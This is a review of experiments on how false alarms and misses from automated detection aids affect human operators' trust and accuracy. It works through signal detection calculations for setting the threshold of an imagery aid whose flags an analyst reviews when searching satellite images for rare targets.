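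The better threshold may also depend on the operator. Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, studied a plan to have a tank gunner also control a ground robot. In a simulated tank, 24 students looked for enemy soldiers, controlled the robot and answered questions over a radio. Vibrating pads around the waist and marks on a screen showed where the targeting software had detected an enemy. On each route with ten enemy soldiers, one version of the software flagged all ten but gave eight false alarms, while the other missed eight but gave no false alarms.

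Participants rated their own ability to concentrate and switch between tasks in a questionnaire. Those who rated themselves highly found more enemy soldiers with the miss-prone software, while those who gave themselves low ratings found more with the false-alarm-prone software. Results on the robot task followed the same pattern. Chen and Terrence think that people who find it hard to do several things at once follow the software even when it is unreliable, which works well if it flags every enemy but badly if it flags only two in ten. More confident participants seemed to ignore many of the alerts and search for themselves.

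This could explain why experiments disagree about which error is worse, but the evidence is thin. Twelve people used each version of the software, so dividing them by questionnaire score leaves about six in each group. The software never flagged civilians, so participants had to find them on their own. Chen and Terrence report that those with high ratings found significantly more civilians with the miss-prone version, while those with low ratings did about equally well with either. But their test statistic for this difference between the groups corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent, above the usual limit of 5 percent. The ratings are also self-reported. This evidence is too weak to justify assigning thresholds by questionnaire, though an agency could reasonably let analysts try more than one threshold and compare their results.

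A few misses may also be enough to reduce reliance sharply. This happened in an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, in which compliance fell only after a larger drop in the PPV.

### The Y-12 break-in

On 28 July 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee and reached the building that holds most of the American stockpile of highly enriched uranium. The alarms worked, but according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO, 20 minutes passed before a single guard came to investigate.

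*Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) attributes officers' failure to respond to the alarm at Y-12 to the hundreds of false alarms there every month. The US Department of Energy Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) describes a more complicated failure. One officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the viewing glass. Another checked with a movable camera, which guards were not supposed to use for this purpose, and didn't notice the intruders although they were in the picture. A fixed camera covering the spot had been broken for about six months. Officers who heard hammering on the wall assumed it was maintenance work because workers often came at night without warning.

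The inspector general discusses false alarms mainly by reporting one senior security official's opinion that they, and the routine of sending guards to make up for broken equipment, may have made the force complacent. The broken camera and the confusion about maintenance would have delayed the response even without false alarms. But Y-12 later added features to reduce them, so its managers evidently thought false alarms were part of the problem.

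The officer who silenced the alarm was almost certainly right to think it was probably false. If Y-12 had 200 false alarms a month and one real intrusion in ten years, only about one alarm in 24,000 would be real. Looking would still minimise the expected harm as long as letting an intruder through was more than 24,000 times as bad as an unnecessary glance through the glass. With bomb-grade uranium inside the building, it surely was. The difficulty is getting someone to look properly after thousands of false alarms.

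People can also respond to false alarms by switching the system off, which most experiments don't allow. Dillon and colleagues recount that the gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had been in an "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms would not wake the crew. In that mode, it didn't matter how readily the crew complied with alarms or how sensitive the gas detectors were.

### From the laboratory to imagery analysis

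Most of these experiments used students with little practice. In the gauge experiment, participants had ten minutes of practice and 40 minutes of testing. Imagery analysts use the same software for months and may learn which flags to distrust, such as those over a lorry park, so they can dismiss false alarms quickly and still check the other flags. But months of false alarms could also lead people to dismiss alarms out of habit, as may have happened at Y-12. The experiments could therefore overstate or understate the effects on experienced analysts.

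Three of the main experiments also used poor aids, which were right only 60 percent of the time. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon which found that aids less than about 70 percent reliable were generally worse than none, so it isn't surprising that people often did better unaided. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, where the aids were 75 percent reliable, extra false alarms did less harm. An agency shouldn't conclude from these results that a good detector at a lenient threshold is worse than no detector.

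A more serious problem is that failures occurred on half the trials in the gauge experiment. This made the two aids' errors symmetrical, but they are far from symmetrical when targets are rare. When the miss-prone aid was silent, there was a failure 44 percent of the time, whereas in the batch of 10,000 images, even with the strict threshold, only about 1 unflagged image in 360 contains a launcher. Analysts would rarely discover a miss and would have much less reason to search for themselves. Searching would also take longer, because a pilot can glance at a gauge, but an analyst would have to open thousands of unflagged images. The laboratory results on misses probably apply better to someone watching live video from one drone than to an analyst working through a queue of satellite images.

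False alarms are a bigger problem when targets are rare, because a smaller share of alerts is correct. The gauge aid that did so much harm had a PPV of 56 percent, and few detectors looking for rare targets come close to that at a lenient threshold. In the batch, the PPV at the lenient threshold is 5 percent. None of the experiments with drones, gauges or tanks tested a PPV near that level, so the size of the effect at 5 percent is a guess, although there is little reason to expect it to be smaller.

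We can at least calculate how large this effect would have to be to change the choice of threshold. Suppose that, for the detector with a d′ of 2, a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The threshold that minimises expected cost then flags 84 of the 100 launchers with 1,583 false alarms, while a stricter one flags 44 with 158. If analysts open every flag and recognise every launcher flagged at the stricter threshold, the lenient threshold still has the lower expected cost as long as they recognise at least 69 percent of the launchers it flags.

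In the gauge experiment, people with the false-alarm-prone aid accepted 93 percent of the correct alerts, well above that limit. Student pilots detected 42 percent of failures when they were busy with something else, well below the limit, and all of them when they had time to look. An analyst who only reviews flags may therefore cope with a lenient threshold that would be a mistake for a drone crew who also have to fly the aircraft and watch a road.

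## What operators do when the two errors count equally

In the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, both faulty aids were wrong on 32 of 80 trials, and people did worse with the one that gave false alarms. Results like this have led some researchers to argue that false alarms do more harm than misses even when the two errors count equally. If they are right, an agency that considers the errors equally bad should set a stricter threshold than the cost formula gives, because the formula leaves out the effect of false alarms on the people who receive them. But researchers have equated the errors in several ways, and the results depend on which way they chose.

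### Five ways to make the errors equal

- **Equal numbers.** One aid makes as many false alarms as misses, or two aids make the same number of errors, one mostly false alarms and the other mostly misses.
- **Mirrored predictive values.** One aid's PPV is the same as the other's NPV, and the reverse, so a flag from one aid deserves as much doubt as a silence from the other.
- **Equal payoffs.** People lose as much for reporting a target that isn't there as for overlooking one that is.
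- **Equal visibility.** People are as likely to notice one error as the other, for instance because the aid displays a verdict on every trial and feedback follows every answer.
- **Equal emphasis.** The instructions ask people to avoid both errors and don't call either one more important.

In a laboratory, several of these can hold at once. Suppose half the images show a target, and a detector with a d′ of 2 has its threshold midway between the scores for images with targets and those without. It misses 16 percent of the targets and flags 16 percent of the other images, so it makes equal numbers of each error. Its PPV and NPV are both 84 percent, and its threshold is also the best if the two errors are equally harmful.

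With launchers in 1 percent of images, the same detector can't meet all these conditions together. If the threshold makes false alarms and misses equally common, there are 68 of each per 10,000 images. If it counts the two errors equally, the detector flags almost nothing and finds 10 launchers in 100. To make the PPV as high as the NPV, the threshold would have to be so strict that the detector flagged about one launcher in 2,800. Experiments with frequent targets can therefore separate people's reactions to the two errors, but no system that searches for rare targets will reproduce the experimental conditions.

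### Equally visible errors

False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, which could be why they did more harm in the gauge experiment. Rice and McCarley (2011) removed this difference in *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use of an automated aid*. Young adults searched simulated X-ray images of baggage with an aid that displayed its verdict as a text message at the start of every trial, whether or not it had detected anything. A second message after each trial gave feedback. Both errors now looked alike on the screen, but false alarms still led to poorer performance and less use of the aid than misses did.

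In a second experiment, Rice and McCarley reworded the aid's messages so that a false alarm read as a neutral message instead of an explicit misjudgment. This reduced the difference between the effects of false alarms and misses. Some of the harm therefore seems to come from messages that are explicitly wrong. Imagery software could avoid such an error by marking a place to look with a plain box instead of labelling a lorry "launcher". Changing the label takes little effort, but analysts would still spend as long checking the lorry.

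Wiczorek and colleagues made the errors equal in more ways. They showed 60 students blurred images of nine digits and asked whether one of the digits was a 3, which it was in half the images. Before each image, a red or green cue indicated "threat" or "no threat". Participants gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one, and saw feedback every time. Two groups had an NPV of 90 percent, with a PPV of 75 percent in one group and 95 percent in the other. The other two groups had a PPV of 90 percent, with an NPV of 75 percent in one and 95 percent in the other.

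The researchers measured how much people used the cues by calculating how far each colour moved a person's threshold from where it was without cues. People responded to red cues in much the same way whether the NPV was 75 or 95 percent. But when the PPV was 75 percent, green cues did not affect their answers, even though a green cue reduced the chance of a 3 from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10.

Ignoring the green cues did not make the false-alarm-prone system worse overall. People whose cues had a PPV of 75 percent and an NPV of 90 percent told the images apart about as well as people whose cues had a PPV of 90 percent and an NPV of 75 percent. Both groups would have done better by following the cues, which had a d′ of 1.93. The two groups together averaged a d′ of 1.64 in the first block of trials with cues and 1.46 in the second. With only 15 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to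 detect a modest effect of the NPV on responses to red cues.

A more recent experiment found no sign that false alarms damage trust more than misses do. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*, asked 68 people to monitor drones with a collision avoidance aid whose two kinds of error were equally noticeable. Trust fell by similar amounts whether the aid was prone to false alarms or to misses. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid and reliance was higher with the false-alarm-prone aid, as expected from their PPV and NPV.

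This result can be reconciled with that of Wiczorek and colleagues, who held the NPV constant while they lowered the PPV. False alarms could weaken reliance somewhat and still leave it stronger than reliance on an aid that often misses targets. But Jackson and colleagues' finding on trust is evidence against the idea that false alarms weaken reliance by making people distrust the aid in general.

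### Equal payoffs

People may still dislike one error more than the other when both are equally visible. Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation ...*, used points to control this. Their participants also screened simulated baggage, either alone or with an aid prone to one of the two errors. The points encouraged some participants to be cautious about reporting a target, some to report one readily, and some to favour neither answer.

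Bartlett and McCarley tested whether people prefer an aid that shares their bias toward or against reporting targets. Someone who is reluctant to report a target might reject a false-alarm-prone aid because it reports so many. The researchers found no such tendency, and no general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses on accuracy or response time. The one difference they found was that people reported targets faster with the miss-prone aid, whether the points encouraged them to report targets or to hold back. This makes sense because an aid that rarely gives false alarms needs less checking when it reports a target.

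The experiment was designed to replicate the earlier baggage result, and McCarley worked on both, so the lack of a general difference is substantial evidence against a universal rule. It doesn't prove that Rice and McCarley's result was due to chance, because points give people a reason to use whatever information the aid provides, which may have reduced a dislike of false alarms that would appear without points.

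Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) studied how often people double-check an aid in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*. They showed 72 students similar images of nine digits for one second each, with a cue that indicated whether a 3 was present. Participants could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the image for another three seconds. As in the earlier experiment, right answers earned 10 points and wrong ones lost 10.

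One of the aids was neutral. It produced equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and its "target" and "no target" cues were each correct 80 percent of the time. Following its cues blindly would earn an average of 6 points per image. For both cues, a second look was therefore worthwhile only if it raised accuracy above 90 percent. Yet people re-checked "no target" cues more often than "target" cues.

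Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people fear overlooking something more than raising a false alarm, even if they lose the same number of points for either. This could also explain why false alarms weaken reliance, since people who fear a miss may stop trusting the aid when it raises no alarm as soon as they notice any fault in it. A simpler explanation for the extra re-checking is that someone who sees a "target" cue can stop after spotting the 3, whereas someone who sees a "no target" cue has to rule out nine blurred digits in one second.

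The simpler explanation fits another of their results. Half the participants believed they were screening for cancer, while the others believed they were sorting two kinds of tissue, labelled A and B, neither of which was a disease. People with the neutral aid re-checked the images without a 3 more often under both descriptions. Fear of missing a cancer can't explain this in the group sorting tissue, although Wiczorek and Meyer think looking for a 3 may have been enough to make people worry about overlooking one.

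How the task was described mattered more with a false-alarm-prone aid, which had a PPV of 60 percent and an NPV of 80 percent. People who thought they were screening for cancer often re-checked both of its cues, while those who thought they were sorting tissue re-checked far less. With a miss-prone aid, people mainly re-checked "no target" cues under either description. This suggests that false alarms make people doubt an aid's "no target" cues mainly when the stakes seem high, as they would in much intelligence work. However, the kind of aid had no statistically significant effect on how people treated the two cues, so the pattern needs to be confirmed in another experiment.

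### Catching the software's mistakes

An agency also needs to know whether analysts catch an aid's errors, which is separate from how much they trust it. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments on this question at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The experiments had 1,435 participants, not counting people removed for answering carelessly.

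Each participant judged 120 cloudy grey images, each containing ten letters. The target was a T with a centred crossbar, and the other letters had crossbars slightly off centre. About 60 percent of the images contained a target. In four of the experiments, a simulated machine-learning model put a blue box around the letter it identified as a T. It made three kinds of mistake: boxing a letter in an image without a T, leaving a T unmarked, and boxing the wrong letter in an image with a T. Participants knew the model could be wrong, but they got no feedback.

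Experiment 1 had no boxes. Its 37 participants found about 74 percent of the targets and were right on 80 percent of all images, which implies they were right on about 90 percent of the images without a target. In Experiment 2, 208 people worked with models that were right on 50 to 95 percent of images and made equal numbers of the three mistakes. The table compares their results at three levels of model accuracy with those of the unaided group.

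| | Right on images where the model gave a false alarm | Right on images where the model missed the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model 70% accurate | 94% | 66% |
| Model 80% accurate | 97% | 67% |
| Model 90% accurate | 89% | 52% |
| Unaided people, on comparable images | about 90% | 74% |

People caught far more of the false alarms than of the misses. To reject a false alarm, they only had to look at the letter in the box, but to find a missed target they had to search the whole image.

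False alarms barely affected accuracy, since people were right about as often as those working unaided. When the model missed a target, however, people were less likely to find it than those who had no model. The true loss may be larger than the table suggests, because Experiment 2 required participants to have a qualification for consistently good work on the recruitment website and Experiment 1 did not.

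Still, the boxes helped overall. People with a model that was right only half the time scored 87 percent and the unaided group scored 80 percent, although the better participants may account for some of the gain. More accurate models raised the total score further, but their remaining mistakes were harder to catch. People caught significantly fewer false alarms from the model that was 95 percent accurate than from the one that was 50 percent accurate, apparently because they had stopped checking the boxes.

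### The same number of errors, all of one kind

Experiment 3 comes closer to the comparison in the gauge experiment. Its 18 versions included some models that made only false alarms and others that made the same number of errors, all of them misses.

| Model | Errors per person | Share of errors people caught | People's accuracy on all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, only false alarms | 36 | 78% | 91% |
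| 70% accurate, only misses | 36 | 48% | 83% |
| 90% accurate, only false alarms | 12 | 64% | 93% |
| 90% accurate, only misses | 12 | 37% | 92% |

Misses did more harm than false alarms in the Sandia experiment, whereas Dixon and colleagues found the opposite. The two tasks differed in what it took to catch each error. In the gauge experiment, people read the same gauge to check an alert as to discover a miss, so once they looked, a miss was no harder to detect than a false alarm. Every false alarm also interrupted a second task. The Sandia participants had no other task and no time limit, and they could dismiss a false alarm by examining one letter.

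Although the models in each pair made equal numbers of errors, the false-alarm-prone model's boxes and the miss-prone model's unmarked images were not equally reliable, because most of the images contained a target. With the less accurate pair, about two thirds of the false-alarm-prone model's boxes were correct, but only a little over half of the images that the miss-prone model left unmarked contained no target. Participants who understood that these unmarked images deserved more doubt than the other model's boxes would have searched them very carefully, but on average people did not search well enough.

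Response times suggest why. People who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they probably had not looked closely at the letter. People who overlooked a missed target took about as long as those who found it, which suggests that they searched and failed. More care would have helped people reject false alarms, but finding a missed target also took skill or luck.

When the models made both types of error, a higher proportion of false alarms sometimes improved people's performance. With a model that was 90 percent accurate, people caught 89 percent of the false alarms when two thirds of its errors were false alarms, and 50 percent when only one third were. They also found more of the missed targets, 44 percent compared with 26 percent, though this difference was not statistically significant. Matzen and colleagues think that false alarms, being easy to notice,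 reminded people that the model could be wrong. This result is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, but it is based on few errors, since each participant saw only four of the rarer type.

### When instructions call one error more important

Experiments 4 and 5 used the models from Experiment 2 that were 70, 80 and 90 percent accurate, and added a final screen of instructions. In Experiment 4, some people read that getting all the images right was most important, others that images with a target mattered most, and others that images without a target mattered most. In Experiment 5, people instead read a warning to look out for the model's mistakes, either in general or mainly of one kind. The table gives averages over the three accuracy levels.

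| Instructions | False alarms caught | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|
| All images matter | 43% | 26% |
| Images with a target matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a target matter most | 57% | 42% |
| Look out for all the model's errors | 59% | 37% |
| Look out for false alarms | 47% | 29% |
| Look out for misses | 43% | 31% |

With equal emphasis on all images or all errors, people again caught more false alarms than misses. In Experiment 4, only emphasis on images without a target made a significant difference, and it helped people find targets that the model had missed. Matzen and colleagues think people took it as a reason to check every image that had no box. With the 70 percent accurate model, people given this emphasis found 51 percent of the missed targets, while those who had read that all images mattered found 28 percent.

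Warning people about one type of error did not help them catch more errors of that type. People told to look out for misses found 31 percent of the missed targets, fewer than people who received the general warning. For both types of error, the general warning also worked better than Experiment 4's request to get all the images right. Matzen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kunar and Watson on cancer detection software. Warning people that the software might cause them to miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use its marks at all improved their answers when the marks were wrong.

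For an agency, the most promising of these instructions is the one that led people to search unmarked images. A supervisor could ask a drone crew to keep scanning the video when the software marks nothing. The instruction would be much harder to follow with a batch of 10,000 satellite images, because checking the unmarked ones would mean doing almost the whole search by hand.

### Why so many people missed both errors

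The rates in Experiments 4 and 5 are far lower than those in Experiment 2, although the models were the same. Matzen and colleagues could not recruit enough people with the website's qualification, so they dropped that requirement from Experiment 3 onwards. They excluded anyone who scored below 60 percent, but a person who followed the boxes without looking would easily score higher than that.

Participants who read that all images mattered and used the 70 percent accurate model caught an average of 41 percent of the false alarms, with a standard deviation of 48 percentage points. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 49, so almost everyone must have caught nearly all the false alarms or nearly none, and hardly anyone scored near the average.

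Participants as a whole found 28 percent of the targets the model had missed. If 41 percent of participants checked the model's work and the rest found none of these targets, those who checked would have found about 68 percent, close to the 66 percent in Experiment 2. On this rough estimate, careful people catch almost every false alarm but still overlook about a third of the missed targets, while careless people accept both kinds of error.

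Among people who barely check, false alarms seem to do about as much harm as misses, even though people catch more of them. Compared with the unaided group in Experiment 1, people who read that all images mattered did about 47 percentage points worse when the model gave a false alarm and 48 points worse when it missed a target. These figures exaggerate the harm, because careless people were easier to identify and exclude when they had no boxes to follow. Still, a manager who worries about careless reviewers can't assume that false alarms are harmless just because they are easy to reject.

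### Trust in an aid with a fixed number of errors

Moving a threshold usually changes the total number of errors as well as the mix of false alarms and misses. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, kept the total the same in a task similar to military work. Seventy people, most of them students, looked for artificial mines that the researchers had inserted into sonar images of the seafloor. Each person used a target recognition aid at two thresholds. The aid's d′ was about 2 at both, and half the images contained a mine.

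| Per 100 images | False alarms | Misses | PPV | NPV | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% | 81% |
| Lenient threshold | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% | 82% |

People trusted the aid about equally at both thresholds. It did not help them at either threshold, since they averaged 84 percent without it after practice. Participants also received no feedback while using the aid, so they may not have noticed many of its errors. The result shows that doubling the false alarms need not reduce trust, but it is weaker evidence about people who open every flag and find out which ones are wrong.

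Knocton and colleagues told half the participants whether the aid's false alarm rate was high or low. The informed participants trusted the aid more and kept their own threshold steady, while the others became more willing to report a mine when the aid reported one. The explanation overstated the higher false alarm rate, giving it as 24 percent of all trials when it was 24 percent of the images without mines, or 12 percent of all trials. The informed participants therefore trusted the aid more even though they had been led to expect twice as many false alarms as it gave.

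People's beliefs about an aid's reliability may also affect how hard they look for its mistakes. In Experiment 2 at Sandia, 98 people underestimated the model's accuracy, 42 overestimated it and 68 judged it correctly. Among those whose model was right only half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy gave correct answers on 67 percent of its errors, compared with 85 percent for people who judged it correctly. Overconfidence may have stopped them searching, but overlooking the model's misses could also have led them to overestimate its accuracy. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (Guzman-Bonilla and Patton, 2026) studies reliability estimates directly by varying how noticeable an aid's errors are and how much experience people have with it.

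People who evaluate software may also count costs that their instructions tell them to ignore. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked participants to rate a simulated system that highlighted people near railway tracks. Participants saw the original images beside the highlighted ones, and a video explained that the system's only task was to detect people, not to judge danger. Yet where people stood relative to the tracks influenced the ratings more than any other factor in the three experiments. An agency that asks analysts to weight every error equally when they score a detector may get scores that reflect how dangerous each target seemed.

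### When both errors are easy to check

If misses are harder to catch because people have to search for the target, they should be no harder to catch than false alarms when no search is needed. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, ran experiments that come close to testing this. Participants looked at fictitious tissue samples of dark and light cells and decided whether each was positive or negative for a disease, according to which colour was more common. A simulated AI labelled every sample. It was wrong on 10 of 60, and for each participant those errors were either all false alarms or all misses.

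People could check a wrong "negative" as easily as a wrong "positive", by looking at the same cells. In the second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 participants, the kind of error had no significant effect on how often people gave the wrong answer. Ease of checking therefore removed most of the difference between the errors, but people still followed a lot of bad advice without checking it. In the third experiment, people with the AI were wrong on about a third of the samples that it mislabelled, while people without it were wrong on 4 percent of the same samples.

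The remaining difference was that participants in all three experiments tended to accept more false alarms than misses, which goes against the idea that people are especially suspicious of false alarms. The tendency was significant in the first experiment, where the colours of the cells might have caused it, and just short of significance in the third. Vicente and Matute had expected people to accept false alarms more readily, since sending a healthy patient for another test seems less serious than overlooking a disease. They add that their participants, who had no medical training, may have seen the two errors as equally important.

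### Do false alarms damage trust while misses escape notice?

The conflicting results would be consistent if false alarms damaged trust and attention more than misses did, while misses were harder to catch. The table lists what was made equal in each experiment and the result.

| Study | What was equal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | Number of errors; mirrored PPV and NPV | False alarms did more harm |
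| Rice and McCarley | Reliability; visibility | False alarms did more harm, but less so with neutral wording |
| Wiczorek and colleagues | Mirrored PPV and NPV; payoffs; visibility | False alarms weakened reliance; accuracy was similar |
| Bartlett and McCarley | Payoffs, for some participants | No general difference |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | Payoffs; PPV and NPV of the neutral aid | People re-checked "no target" cues more |
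| Knocton and colleagues | Total errors; d′ | No difference in trust |
| Matzen and colleagues | Number of errors; emphasis, for some participants | People caught fewer misses |
| Jackson and colleagues | Visibility | Similar loss of trust |
| Vicente and Matute | Number of errors; visibility; ease of checking | No significant difference |

There is good evidence that misses are harder to catch than false alarms when people have to search for the target. People caught a smaller share of misses than of false alarms in all the Sandia conditions that included both. Research on cancer detection is consistent with this. In Kunar (2022), *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people relied too heavily on the software's marks when they searched for tumours. Incorrect marks also led them to report more tumours that weren't there than they did without marks,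 so they did not reliably reject false alarms either. Vicente and Matute's results suggest that the difference largely disappears when people can check both errors at a glance.

The evidence that the two errors affect trust differently is much weaker. The two experiments in the table that asked people how much they trusted the aid found no difference between the errors. Müller cites an older experiment by Madhavan and colleagues in which easily noticed false alarms and easily noticed misses also had similar effects on trust. Rice and McCarley found that people used a false-alarm-prone aid less than a miss-prone one, but wording reduced the effect, and the follow-up experiment with points did not find a general difference.

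False alarms consistently reduce compliance, but much of that reduction is a reasonable response to a lower PPV. Their effect on attention varies with the task. False alarms delayed busy pilots and people reading gauges, but they seem to have kept some participants alert at Sandia, where people had nothing else to do. An agency would do better to ask how long its analysts take to check a flag, and what they put aside to do it, than to assume that every false alarm does extra harm by reducing trust.

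None of this justifies a standard penalty for false alarms when an agency considers the two errors equally bad. The agency could instead measure the effects on its own analysts by inserting images with known contents into their work. The main obstacle is that targets are rare. If 1 percent of images contain a target, an analyst would have to view 3,600 images to see 36 targets, the number that the least accurate miss-prone model at Sandia overlooked. That would take five hours at five seconds per image, the pace of unaided participants at Sandia.

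## Choosing the aid's threshold when a person makes the final decision

The cost-minimising rule assumes the aid's verdict is final, but in intelligence work an analyst usually decides what to report. The best threshold then depends on which images the analyst sees. Under full review, the analyst sees every image with the aid's verdict, much as a drone crew watches video with boxes drawn on it. Under flagged-only review, the analyst sees only the images the aid flagged.

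In both cases, a false alarm now means reporting a launcher that isn't there, and a miss means a launcher that nobody reports. Review time is counted separately. Suppose again that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The aid with a d′ of 2 flags 84 of the 100 launchers in the batch of 10,000 images and 1,583 of the other 9,900 images. The analyst has a d′ of 1.5 and, working alone with the best cutoff, would find 78 launchers and make 2,264 false reports.

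### Full review

D. E. Robinson and R. D. Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model in 1985 to describe how a person should use an aid that gives only a yes-or-no output. The person weighs the evidence in the image as usual, but needs less of it to report a target when the aid has flagged one and more when it has not.

The size of the adjustment follows from Bayes' rule. A flag multiplies the odds of a launcher by HR/FAR, where HR and FAR are the aid's hit rate and false alarm rate. The person can therefore accept evidence that is weaker by the same factor. If β is the best cutoff without an aid, expressed as a likelihood ratio, the two new cutoffs are

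after a flag: β × FAR / HR

after silence: β × (1 − FAR) / (1 − HR).

In the example, β is 0.99. A flag raises the chance of a launcher from 1 percent to about 5 percent and lowers the cutoff to 0.19, so the analyst should report a launcher even if the image looks up to five times more typical of empty ground than of a launcher. If the aid does not flag the image, the chance falls to about 1 in 530 and the cutoff rises to 5.3. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the ratio between the two cutoffs depends only on the aid. Analysts with different skill levels and different costs should therefore all make the same relative adjustment.

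*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the formulas for the pair's performance. With its cutoff of 0.19, the analyst accepts 97 percent of the flagged launchers and 64 percent of the false flags. With the cutoff of 5.3, the analyst reports 36 percent of the launchers that the aid missed and 3 percent of the remaining images. Therefore

pair's hit rate = 0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.36 = 87 percent

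pair's false alarm rate = 0.16 × 0.64 + 0.84 × 0.03 = 13 percent.

The aid alone has rates of 84 and 16 percent, so adding the analyst reduces both errors. The total cost falls from the equivalent of about 3,160 false alarms to 2,550. Working alone, the analyst would find 78 percent of launchers, but should report only 36 percent of those the aid missed. In the Sandia experiments, people using the model also found fewer of the targets it had missed than unaided people did. Some loss of this kind results from correctly treating the absence of an alert as evidence that no target is present.

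The gain from combining an aid and a person is small if one is much better than the other. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an aid with a d′ of 2 and a person with a d′ of 1 can reach a combined d′ of about 2.06. If both have a d′ of 1, they can reach 1.3.

All these figures assume that the errors are independent, meaning that a launcher the aid misses is no harder than any other for the analyst to see. That is doubtful when both work from the same image, since a camouflage net can hide a launcher from both. In the extreme case, where the analyst's evidence is just a blurred copy of the aid's, no choice of cutoffs could beat accepting every verdict from the aid, and the pair would stay at 84 and 16 percent. Even a correlation of 0.5 between their evidence removes most of the gain. An analyst who saw the aid's exact score and combined it perfectly with their own impression would then reach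 a d′ of only 2.08, compared with 2.5 if the errors were independent. An analyst adds more by using information the software lacks, such as last week's image of the same clearing or a report that the missile unit has left.

### Flagged-only review

If the analyst sees only flagged images, a launcher has to pass both the aid and the analyst:

pair's hit rate = aid's hit rate × analyst's hit rate on flagged launchers.

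In the example, the combined detection rate is 0.84 × 0.97, or 82 percent. Even a perfect analyst can't recover the 16 launchers that the aid missed. The false alarm rates also multiply, giving a combined rate of about 10 percent.

The next table compares total costs when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. In each row, the aid's threshold was set using a different assumption about how bad a miss is. The analyst uses the best cutoffs in every row.

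| Assumed cost of a miss, in false alarms | Images flagged | Aid alone | Flagged-only review | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 9,030 | 9,030 | 4,290 |
| 10 | 202 | 5,740 | 5,730 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 1,667 | 3,160 | 2,850 | 2,550 |
| 170 | 2,380 | 3,320 | 2,750 | 2,610 |

When the analyst reviews everything, they make up for much of the harm from a badly set threshold. But if they see only what the aid flags, they can't catch the launchers that an overly strict threshold excludes.

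Flagged-only review also works best with a more lenient threshold than the aid would need alone. The analyst will reject some of the extra false flags, so each one does less harm. An image is worth flagging when

q × C_M × h > (1 − q) × C_FA × f + r,

where q is the probability of a launcher, C_M and C_FA are the costs of a miss and a false alarm, h and f are the shares of launchers and of other images that the analyst would accept after a flag, and r is the cost of reviewing one image.

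If review time didn't matter, the best threshold for this analyst would be the one in the last row. It would add about four launchers to the reports, but the analyst would have to open 700 more images. For a better analyst, the best threshold is much more lenient. With a d′ of 3, it would flag about 5,700 images, and the analyst and aid together would report 94 launchers instead of 83. Reviewing those images at a minute each would take 94 hours, so most teams will need a stricter threshold to keep the number of images within what they can review.

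Reviewing the whole batch would take 167 hours, compared with 28 for only the 1,667 flagged images. In the extra 139 hours, reviewers would find about six more launchers and make about 260 more false reports. Full review therefore suits live video and other small collections better than a large archive of satellite images.

### People adjust their cutoffs too little

People move their cutoffs in the right direction but usually not far enough. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", and Meyer and Kuchar cite examples from dental X-rays, factory inspection and military target detection. People also tend to give some weight to a useless aid. In one group of experiments, participants kept responding to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system.

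Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured the shortfall with an aid that was right 93 percent of the time. In three experiments with about 36 people each, participants judged whether a pattern of dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. They knew how accurate the aid was, and they saw after every trial whether their own answer was correct.

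The aid helped, but participants moved their cutoffs only about half as far as the contingent criterion model prescribes. In the first experiment, with orange counted as the target, they had 82 percent hits and 14 percent false alarms without the aid, and 90 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms with it. If they had copied every one of the aid's verdicts, they would have had about 93 percent hits and 7 percent false alarms. Participants still moved their cutoffs too little in the third experiment, where they earned points for correct answers.

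Bartlett and McCarley warn that someone who copied the aid on some trials and ignored it on others would also seem to lean towards its verdicts, without adjusting a cutoff. Participants' overall sensitivity was close to what copying the aid on a random 93 percent of trials would produce, but their apparent cutoffs did not fit that explanation either.

Whatever the mental process, we can calculate what a partial adjustment would do in the launcher example.

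| Analyst's adjustment | Full review: launchers found | Full review: false reports | Full review: total cost | Flagged-only: launchers found | Flagged-only: false reports | Flagged-only: total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 2,264 | 4,510 | 65 | 362 | 3,830 |
| Half | 85 | 1,475 | 2,940 | 76 | 673 | 3,050 |
| Full | 87 | 1,278 | 2,550 | 82 | 1,017 | 2,850 |

An analyst who makes only half the needed adjustment still does slightly better than the aid alone, which has a total cost of 3,160. An analyst who makes no adjustment does worse under either kind of review. With flagged-only review, an analyst who holds flagged images to the ordinary standard rejects 19 of the 84 launchers that the aid found. A more lenient aid could offset only part of this loss. Flagging about 3,560 images would lower the total cost to 3,450, which is still higher than that of the aid alone.

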